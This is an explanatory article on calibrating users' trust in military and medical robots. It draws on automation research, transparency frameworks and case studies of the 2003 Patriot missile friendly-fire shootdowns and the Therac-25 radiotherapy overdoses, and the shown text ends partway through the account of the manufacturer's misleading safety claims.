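# Calibrating users' trust in military and medical robots: mental models, stated capabilities and transparency

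## Trust, reliance and the user's picture of a robot

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a machine to what the machine can do. The idea comes from research on workplace automation, where operators had to decide when to leave a task to the equipment and when to step in. It now also applies to robots, including those that carry weapons, search for bombs, assist surgeons or hand out medicines. Trusting these robots too much or too little can kill. A crew may fire at a target that the robot has wrongly identified, or a patient may refuse treatment from a robot that works.

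Ordinary automation has produced both errors. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, mentions the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground. Some paper mills had the opposite problem: operators rejected the automatic controllers, and the mills lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

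### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help achieve that person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A surgeon who could foresee every movement of a robot arm would not need to trust it, and neither would someone who had nothing to lose if it failed.

Reliance is the behaviour of letting the machine act or following its advice. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this scheme, so other factors also affect whether it leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic mode but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than the mode saves.

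People can also rely on a robot without trusting it much. Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013) point out in *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* that a soldier might always send the robot to deal with a bomb, no matter how confident the soldier is of disarming it by hand. Disarming it by hand would risk a life, so the choice shows little about how well the soldier expects the robot to perform.

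A user's trust in a robot also differs from the robot's trustworthiness in a given setting, which may be higher or lower than the user supposes.

The standard terms for poor reliance on automation come from *Humans and automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to fail to monitor the machine or to make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. If a fault occurs in one case out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the healthy cases, about ten of every eleven alarms are false. An operator may reasonably learn from experience to ignore these alarms, but will then probably ignore the real one too.

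Parasuraman and Riley also use the term abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, which is a reason not to treat every case of bad reliance as the user's mistake. Military researchers soon adopted these terms. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, starts from the observation that operators often underuse some automated aids (disuse) and rely too heavily on others (misuse).

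### Calibration, and why one average is not enough

Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's capabilities. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust". *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for measuring trust while people use an AI system, expresses the comparison as H − M, where H is an estimate of the user's trust and M is an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. The user is well calibrated if the gap, positive or negative, is no bigger than a chosen threshold. A gap beyond the threshold is overtrust if positive and undertrust if negative. Riskier uses call for a smaller threshold.

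According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the literature on automation uses a stricter definition, in which trust is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A user who arrives at the right level of trust by luck, or because the robot has a friendly face, does not meet this definition. The stricter test is useful because if the robot changes, nothing keeps that user's trust at the right level.

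Lee and See add two further properties. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user with poor resolution, who trusts a robot equally whether it succeeds at grasping 60% or 90% of the time. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A user who has watched a robot grasp objects reliably and assumes it will also hand them over safely lacks functional specificity. Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability as they happen, including those caused by a change in the surroundings.

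An invented case makes the point about surroundings exact. A robot searches damaged buildings and reports whether each room holds a person. In clear air its report is right 95% of the time, and in smoke 60%. The operator, judging alone from the same pictures, is right 80% of the time in either condition. Smoke fills 30% of the rooms. Over 1,000 rooms, three ways of using the robot give these numbers of correct answers:

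| What the operator does | Clear air (700 rooms) | Smoke (300 rooms) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never relies on the robot | 560 | 240 | 800 (80%) |
| Always relies on the robot | 665 | 180 | 845 (84.5%) |
| Relies on it only in clear air | 665 | 240 | 905 (90.5%) |

The robot's average accuracy is 84.5%. An operator who knows only that figure will compare it with their own 80% and rely on the robot everywhere. This gives more correct answers than working alone, but 60 fewer per 1,000 than the selective policy, and the entire shortfall occurs in smoke.

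If half the rooms have smoke, the robot's average falls to 77.5%. By the same reasoning, the operator will now switch it off and score 80%, when relying on it only in clear air would have scored 87.5%. The operator's mistake changes from misuse to disuse when smoke fills about 43% of the rooms. An accurate average can therefore lead to misuse in one building and disuse in the next, even though the robot's performance in clear air and in smoke hasn't changed.

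The formula from *CRiDiT* gives the same result for the operator in the first building who expects the robot to be right 84.5% of the time in every room. The gap between expectation and performance is plus 24.5 percentage points in smoke and minus 10.5 in clear air. Weighted by the number of rooms, the gaps average zero, so this operator is perfectly calibrated on average but miscalibrated in every room. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, states that users have to recognise situations of high and low reliability and adapt their reliance, and that raising or lowering their general level of trust will not achieve this.

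If the maker had tested the robot in buildings where only 10% of the rooms had smoke, the manual could truthfully give a figure of 91.5%. Makers therefore need to give the test conditions with every stated capability, meaning any claim about what the robot can do that users get from the maker, the manual or the robot itself.

The arithmetic assumes that the operator can see that there is smoke, that every mistake is equally serious, and that the operator judges as well in smoke as in clear air. The last assumption is the least likely to hold. If smoke cut the operator's accuracy to 50%, relying on the robot everywhere would again score 84.5%, and relying on it only in clear air would score 81.5%. Ososky and colleagues make the general point that a robot may do badly at part of a task where the human does worse. To rely on a robot well, operators need a fair idea of their own performance as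 well as the robot's.

### Measuring trust

Researchers measure trust by asking people about it or by watching what they do. The most widely used questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has twelve statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", and people rate each from 1 to 7. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, in *Trust in Automation* (2025), found that the original paper met 46% of their guidelines for building a scale. The paper did not define trust or test the scale's validity. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) has since validated the twelve statements. It also produced a three-statement version, because stopping to answer twelve questions interrupts the work and may change how people deal with the machine.

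Behavioural measures count how often people accept, override or interrupt the machine. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), written about legal AI, measures appropriate reliance by how often a user accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. In the first smoke-filled building, the operator who always relies on the robot accepts all 845 of its correct reports and catches none of the 155 wrong ones. The operator who relies on it only in clear air accepts 79% of the correct reports and sets aside 77% of the wrong ones. Both rates are needed, since an operator who rejected every report would "catch" every error.

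A questionnaire score alone cannot show whether trust is calibrated, because calibration compares trust with the robot's performance and the questionnaire measures only trust. People's ratings also sometimes differ from their actions. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure them in largely the same way, often by counting how many times users follow the machine's advice. A paper that reports better-calibrated trust may therefore have measured only reliance.

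### The mental model

To rely on a robot in clear air but not in smoke, an operator has to know that smoke makes it less reliable. That knowledge is part of a mental model, the user's picture of what a machine can do, what its goal is and when it fails. The term goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943. People use such a model to predict the results of different actions, which the engineer Jens Rasmussen described in 1979 as experiments on an internal representation. Ososky and colleagues claim that appropriate trust depends more on the user's mental model than on the robot's true reliability. A robot whose failures users can predict may be more useful than a better one whose failures surprise them.

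A user's mental model of a high-risk robot needs to cover its capabilities, goals and reliability, because a mistake about any one of them can make accurate knowledge of the other two useless.

Capabilities are what the robot can do. When people don't know a robot's capabilities, they fill the gaps with what they know of humans. According to *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025), people commonly assume that a robot has the same field of view as a person. Someone who steps up beside a moving robot on that assumption may be standing where it has no sensor coverage. Treating robots as people can even lead someone to risk their life. Ososky and colleagues repeat the story of a soldier in Iraq who ran across a battlefield under machine-gun fire to "rescue" his robot.

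Goals are what the robot is trying to do now. A robot that is able to carry a wounded soldier may instead be on its way to recharge its battery. Ososky and colleagues distinguish trust in a robot's ability from trust in its intention, the confidence that it is working for the team's benefit, and note that a person can have one without the other. For a machine, "intention" means the goals its designers and operators have given it, and whether the designers had its present use in mind.

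Reliability is how often the robot performs a given task correctly under given conditions. It should be considered separately from capability because a demonstration can prove a capability in a minute without showing how reliable the robot is. The ground robots that Carlson and Murphy surveyed in 2005, including the Talon and PackBot models used against roadside bombs, ran for only 6 to 20 hours between failures. Users also need to know what failure looks like. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* describes a field study of control panel operators at petrochemical plants. The study led the researchers to broaden their definition of a mental model from an understanding of how something works to one that also includes how it fails and what workarounds exist.

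Lee and See use slightly different categories. They list performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it) as the bases of trust. Performance covers capabilities and reliability, and purpose is close to goals, so process is the main addition. Most users will never understand a robot's algorithms, but some knowledge of process helps them judge its reliability in untested conditions. A user who knows that the search robot depends on an ordinary camera can guess that smoke will be a problem before anyone has produced the 60% figure.

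In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, calls users' misunderstanding of a system's capabilities or limits a significant contributor to incidents of harm. Pagliarani and colleagues observe that a person who underestimates a robot avoids it, and so never sees what it can do and keeps the low opinion. A person who overestimates it may discover the mistake through a collision.

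A user's mental model of a robot can go out of date even if it was correct at first. Hardware wears while months of uneventful use make the user more confident. Some robots are controlled by a learned policy, which is a neural network trained to control the robot rather than a plan written by a programmer. The policy may change with further training while users still expect the behavior they saw on the first day.

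### What an inspectable robot would report

To form an accurate picture of a robot, users need transparency, which is the information that the robot or its maker exposes about how the robot works, what it is doing and how well it is doing it. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, found no agreement on how much information this should include. The Principles of Robotics, which a British research council published in 2011, required only that a robot should not deceive vulnerable users and that its machine nature should be plain. An online manual could satisfy that, but users would have to find and understand it. Other researchers had equated transparency with reports of a system's tendency to err, or with alerts when the robot detects its own abnormal behaviour. Such alerts are useful, but a robot may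 not detect that it is misbehaving.

Theodorou and colleagues wanted a definition of transparency that also applies when a robot is working normally. They call a robot "transparent to inspection" if its end user can request accurate, understandable accounts of its capabilities, its goals, its progress towards them, its sensory inputs, its reliability and any unexpected events. The table gives an invented example of each item for a robot that searches a road for buried bombs and for one that brings medicines to patients on a ward.

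| Inspection item | Bomb-search robot | Medicine robot |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Detects metal-cased charges to a depth of 30 cm; cannot detect plastic-cased ones | Dispenses tablets from sealed cartridges; cannot tell whether a patient has swallowed them |
| Goals | Search the left lane as far as the bridge, then return | Give the evening heart tablets to the patient in bed 4 |
| Progress towards goals | 140 of 400 metres searched; two patches skipped | Tablets in the cup; patient has not yet taken it |
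| Sensory inputs | Ground radar normal; dust covers half the camera's view | Wristband scanned; cup still full by weight |
| Reliability | Finds 9 in 10 test charges in dry soil and 6 in 10 in wet soil; soil here is wet | Picks the right tablet 9,998 times in 10,000 when the cartridge label is readable |
| Unexpected events | Position jumped by four metres at 14:06 | Cartridge jammed at 20:02; one dose not given |

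Because reliability can vary with conditions, as the smoke example shows, the reliability row gives a separate figure for each condition. For the bomb-search robot, it also identifies the current condition. Theodorou and colleagues endorse a similar earlier recommendation that people overseeing a robot that finds and attacks targets should always have access to its reliability in the current situation.

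Accuracy is the hardest requirement in the definition to meet. A robot can display a figure for its own reliability even if no one has tested it, and a user who believes a wrong figure is worse off than one who has none. Reports and records on the six items are inspection-grade when they are good enough for a user, a certifier or an accident investigator to check. Theodorou and colleagues set no such standard of proof. They had already built a live display of a robot's decisions, but they said further work had to test their beliefs about transparency.

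They single out military and medical robots because the risk is high and the user may have no second chance. Their medical example is a robot that cares for elderly people. Patients who fear or distrust it may refuse to use it and miss their treatment, while patients who don't notice that it has broken down may keep using it and endanger their health. Their military example is a machine that mistakes a civilian building for a terrorist hideout and acts against it, which raises the question of whether the fault lies with the unreliable robot or the user who trusted its sensors. Since nobody can undo the damage, they argue that accountability must not only assign blame but also help people find the error and prevent the next one. That requires a record of what the robot sensed and what it was trying to do.

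Military and medical robots call for different displays. A military robot usually has a trained operator, and Theodorou and colleagues recommend that it show and record as much about its behaviour as possible. Users without technical training, including many patients, learn little from raw sensor readings and may do better with an overview. More disclosure can also overload any user, and it creates stores of sensitive data that hackers may want. It may make a companion robot for sick children less effective, if part of the benefit comes from the child's belief that the robot is more than a machine.

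## Patriot missile crews in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times the Patriot computer had classified a track as an incoming missile, and the crew accepted the classification. Patriots also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one. The crews had much better reason to trust Patriot to hit a ballistic missile than to tell a missile from an aircraft.

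### How Patriot engages a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two soldiers watch radar screens. The computer classifies each object the radar tracks by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answers an identification signal. The screens then show a symbol for the type of object, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions. A battalion command post links the batteries to each other and to the rest of the air-defence network.

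*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system doesn't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort the interceptor in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His main complaint is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence an engagement.

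Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the radar picture is more cluttered and ambiguous. The Army at first told units not to use the mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to direct each step.

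*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television report by a journalist embedded with a Patriot battalion, describes a console tab that operators could use when they doubted a symbol. The tab gave more data on the track, including whether it was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but using the tab took time that the crew might not have.

### The Tornado

The Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, reports that the aircraft's flight profile met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as it began its descent. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from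 Iraq.

The screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal and got no answer. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted version, was working, but the aircraft's transponder had probably failed. The board thought the most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a complete loss of power would presumably have disabled both modes.

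The crew also lacked the wider air picture. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked largely on its own. The term does not refer to automatic mode.

According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, believing they were acting in self-defence, and the missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little focus on spotting false alarms.

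*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time available at less than 10 seconds, but gives no basis for the figure and mentions it while discussing ballistic missiles. The RAF board had witness statements from both countries, so its estimate is better supported. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence. The crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

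### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, a precaution that played a part in the next accident. On standby, the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier after a mission over central Iraq. According to Central Command's account, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, detected the same object and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. According to Riggs's Army sources, the second battery's screen showed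 a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself.

The tactical director at the command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready would fire. The director either didn't know this or had forgotten it. Two interceptors launched before anyone had checked the speed data, and the F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

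Investigators disagree about what the radars detected. According to Central Command, the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference produced a false track, and that the interceptor, which has its own seeker, searched for the nonexistent missile and found the jet instead. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, describes a mechanism that could reconcile the two accounts: Patriot radars operating close together and tracking the same aircraft could generate a false missile trajectory. Riggs reports that the battalion's data recorders were out of order, which made a full reconstruction nearly impossible.

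If interference between the radars was the cause, their agreement was poor evidence of a real missile. Suppose each radar shows a false missile on one flight in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both radars will make the same mistake on one flight in a million. But if the radars cause each other's errors, when one shows a false missile, the other may nearly always show it too.

About 100 miles to the south, another battery had orders to fire at the second F/A-18, whose symbol had also changed to a missile. This battery was farther from the supposed threat and had more time. Its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire.

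### A rare error among 41,000 flights

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. Ding counts three out of 12 (25%) by including an incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The Patriot did not fire, but the F-16's pilot fired at the battery. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover.

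The Patriot system rarely mistook aircraft for missiles relative to the number of flights, although the 18% figure makes the error look common. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. The Defense Science Board compares the sorties with the nine missile engagements, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1.

As with alarms for rare faults, the danger comes from the base rate, here nine real missiles to 41,000 friendly sorties. If Patriot recognises all nine missiles but also classifies a fraction *f* of friendly sorties as missiles, friendly aircraft make up 41,000*f* / (41,000*f* + 9) of its missile classifications.

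| Friendly sorties classified as missiles | Number of false missiles | Share of all "missiles" that are friendly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 on average | 4% |

Even a system that classified 99.9% of friendly flights correctly would therefore be wrong about four out of five times when it identified a target as a missile. A missing IFF reply is weak evidence of a missile for the same reason. If only 1% of friendly sorties failed to reply, that would be 410 flights, compared with nine missiles.

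The Board notes that the roughly 60 Patriot fire units deployed could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable failure could lead to a shootdown.

The real figures were probably worse than those in the fourth row, because the 18% counts only the occasions when Patriot fired. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, some of which matched no aircraft. Crews held their fire on most of these.

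All nine real targets were ballistic missiles. The only target that a US Patriot engaged as an anti-radiation missile during the war was the Tornado, a misidentified aircraft. Iraq flew almost no aircraft, and Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing director, observed in *Patriot plane postmortem* (2003) that almost any aircraft over the country had to be American or British.

This argument has limits, because a ratio for the whole war doesn't give the odds at one place and time. The crews near Karbala had intelligence that predicted heavy missile attacks there, with chemical warheads. The stakes are also unequal. If a missile would kill 100 soldiers and a mistaken shot would kill two airmen, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds about 2%, so a crew could rationally fire at a symbol that was wrong four times out of five. The base rate is therefore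 a reason to check missile symbols whenever there is time, as there was with the Tornado, not to ignore them.

### Trust, training and software

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The Mode 4 identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery to operate largely on its own. Patriot was also largely automatic, and its operators were trained to trust the software, an approach better suited to heavy missile attacks than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The Board wanted operators to have more control.

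Hawley's team studied the human factors in 2004 at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre and worried about his operators' "absolute trust in automation". The team traced the problem to abuse, in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, because Patriot's designers had paid little attention to whether crews could do the tasks left to them. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets. Software upgrades did not fully fix the misclassification, and operator training and procedures never covered it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate but never tested the assumption.

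Operators were poorly prepared to do so. Hawley reports that the Army put inexperienced people in key positions and trained them through what its own board of inquiry called "rote drills". Crews who were good at the drills believed they were ready for combat. According to an Army briefing quoted by Government Executive, 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had also weakened the skills needed to track aircraft. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if it formally meets the requirement for "positive human control", a forerunner of current US policy on autonomous weapons.

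Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he had a settled view when he assessed the accidents. But by then the RAF board had criticised the training and the instruction to trust the system, and the Defense Science Board made a similar criticism.

Ding puts the main fault earlier, in how the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, developed the software. They used a "waterfall" process, which runs in sequence from requirements through design and development to testing and deployment. Operators had little say until the end, when changing the basic design was too expensive. He argues that better crews would probably not have made much difference, because they would still have had very little time and information for deciding whether to override the computer.

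Some of the evidence supports him. The software's broad missile criteria were a design choice, and more training would not have narrowed them. A console on which "ready" can mean "fire" is also a design problem. But the battery that spared the second F/A-18 shows that a crew with time to check could overrule the classification, and the RAF board thought a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. The Army could also have told crews what its tests had found without redesigning anything.

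The two accounts overlap more than Ding's framing suggests. Ding relies heavily on Hawley, who also criticises the waterfall process and warns against blaming operators for decisions made years earlier. They differ mainly on how much a better crew could have done, which probably differs for each aircraft. Training to wait and check might well have saved the Tornado. At the battery that hit the F/A-18, the crew had only seconds and the launch was automatic, so the design left them little chance to stop it. Even so, a director who kept the firing mode in mind might have given a different order.

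### What the crews could not inspect

For the six inspection items, the crews lacked accurate information about capabilities and reliability and had very little about unexpected events. They had some of the information they needed about goals and sensory inputs.

| Inspection item | What the crews had |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | A false belief, which the Army left uncorrected, that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles |
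| Goals | An automatic firing mode that the tactical director did not know about or forgot |
| Progress towards goals | A track, a predicted impact point and a report that the target was destroyed |
| Sensory inputs | No IFF reply, and no way to tell a missile from a friend with a broken transponder; speed data on a separate tab |
| Reliability | Nothing in training about the misclassifications found in tests |
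| Unexpected events | No warning from a battery in Jordan that had seen false missile tracks before the invasion |

Progress was covered best, but the display could still mislead crews about it. After the F/A-18 was hit, the screens indicated that a missile had been destroyed, and the crews celebrated.

Better information on reliability might not have prevented that shootdown. The battalion's soldiers had already seen many false tracks and were struggling to tell them from real ones. According to Riggs's sources, the F/A-18's symbol looked highly credible and unlike any earlier false track. A single error rate for all missile symbols would have helped little, because the crew needed to know how often this kind of symbol was wrong and that two radars could share an error. Later experiments examined whether soldiers make good use of such figures.

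The next day the same battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and the crew had lost contact with the command post. They had authority to fire but didn't, because they no longer trusted the system. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft, in which case holding fire was the right decision. But the crew's distrust was general, so they would not have fired at a real missile among the 15 either.

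### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. This stopped the shootdowns, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask for permission. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested. The Air Force still held the authority to approve firing in 2017.

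Other changes dealt with specific failures. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios for battalion command posts and software that identified and classified aircraft better. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and an IFF check with a controller after every take-off.

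In the Army's early testing of a major software upgrade meant to correct the problems of 2003, Hawley found that friendly-fire shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. The test crews had also been poorly trained, so the results cannot show how much of the problem was due to the software.

By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot is sometimes wrong. Trainees practised on incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that the training was not much longer than before, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar incidents continued in tests of new software, particularly when crews faced unscripted events they had not trained for.

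## The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects. Its operators were trained and used it routinely. They and the hospital physicists believed an overdose was almost impossible, largely because the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had said so.

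The machine only carried out a prescription that an operator typed in, so it was not strictly a robot. But, as with a surgical robot, a computer moved its parts and controlled something that could kill the patient, and staff had to judge from a screen whether it was working.

No official body fully investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together the main account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, from lawsuits, letters and government records. *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), a magazine article based partly on interviews with the physicists, notes that Leveson had been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits. AECL told Rose that the 1993 account was inaccurate in places but declined to say where.

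### Two beams and a turntable

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a beam. It treated shallow tumours with the electrons directly, using magnets to spread the beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays. A cone-shaped filter evened out the X-rays but also absorbed most of them, so X-ray mode needed about 100 times as much beam current as electron mode.

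A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. The main danger was that the machine would fire at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, so that nothing weakened or spread the beam.

The earlier Therac-20 had hardware interlocks, which are circuits and mechanical devices that keep the beam off when the set-up is unsafe. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL ignored programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without giving a justification.

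### The timing fault

An operator entered a prescription by moving a cursor down the screen. When the cursor reached the bottom, the program treated the prescription as complete, and one routine began setting up the beam for the chosen mode. This included setting several magnets, which took about eight seconds. The routine should have checked for changes to the prescription throughout, but a programming error made it stop checking after the first magnet. The separate routine that positioned the turntable did respond to later changes.

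An operator could type "x" for X-ray by mistake, reach the bottom of the screen, then go back, change the mode to "e" for electron and return, all within eight seconds. The turntable then moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The screen showed the corrected prescription, and no part of the program checked that the turntable position matched the beam settings. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) points out that the operator had no way of knowing whether the machine had accepted the change.

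### At the console in Tyler, Texas

By March 1986 the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years. On 21 March a man came for his ninth treatment, a dose of 180 rads to his upper back. The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single treatment is about 200 rads. The operator settled him on the table, closed the door of the shielded room and sat down at the console. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she could not see or hear him.

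According to Leveson and Turner, the operator typed the prescription quickly, as she had learned to do, then noticed that she had entered "x" instead of "e". This was a common slip, because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen displayed "verified" and "beam ready", and she pressed "B" to turn the beam on.

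The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause". The dose display showed 6 monitor units, the machine's measure of radiation delivered, out of the 202 the operator had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed, and the machine stopped again with the same message and reading.

The patient had felt what seemed like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. Later simulations indicated an overdose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescription. He died of complications five months later.

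Pressing "P" was a reasonable response to the screen. A reading of 6 out of 202 indicated that the patient had received only 3% of his treatment and needed the rest. But the reading was low because the beam was so intense that it saturated the sensors that measured the dose.

The operator had a sheet attached to the machine that described Malfunction 54 only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. Continuing was safe only if it was too low. The hospital's manuals did not explain the code. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, AECL had expected to use these messages only during its own development work.

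Experience had also led the operator to think stoppages were harmless. The Therac-25 could shut down in two ways. A "suspend" required a complete reset, but the operator could clear a "pause" by pressing "P", up to five times in a row. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that malfunction messages were so common that she had become insensitive to them. She had heard about "so many safety mechanisms" in training that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

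This is the false-alarm problem that Parasuraman and Riley described, except that most of the stoppages reflected real faults, such as a low dose rate. Those faults rarely mattered to the patient, so an operator who concluded that pauses were nearly always harmless was right, but she had no way to recognise the rare exception.

### What AECL told the hospitals

The first Tyler accident was the fourth overdose. After each of the first three, AECL had either denied that an overdose was possible or announced that it had made the machine much safer.

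| Overdose | What AECL told users afterwards |
|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, 3 June 1985 | The machine could not fire an electron beam without spreading it |
| Hamilton, Ontario, 26 July 1985 | A faulty switch was the suspected cause; after modifications, safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude" |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the injury |
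| Tyler, Texas, 21 March 1986 | An overdose was impossible, and AECL knew of no others |
| Tyler, Texas, 11 April 1986 | The fault was real, once the hospital had shown AECL how to produce it |
| Yakima, Washington, 17 January 1987 | A second software fault could explain the overdose |

Tim Still, the physicist at Marietta, asked AECL whether the machine could work in electron mode without spreading the beam. This was almost exactly the right question, but AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not. Still told Rose that after he raised the matter with colleagues and a professional organisation, AECL warned him by phone that such talk was libel unless he had proof.

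The claim AECL made after the Hamilton accident did the most visible damage. AECL derived the figure of five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, from an analysis of the switch that indicated the turntable's position. It had been unable to reproduce the switch failure, and it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause.

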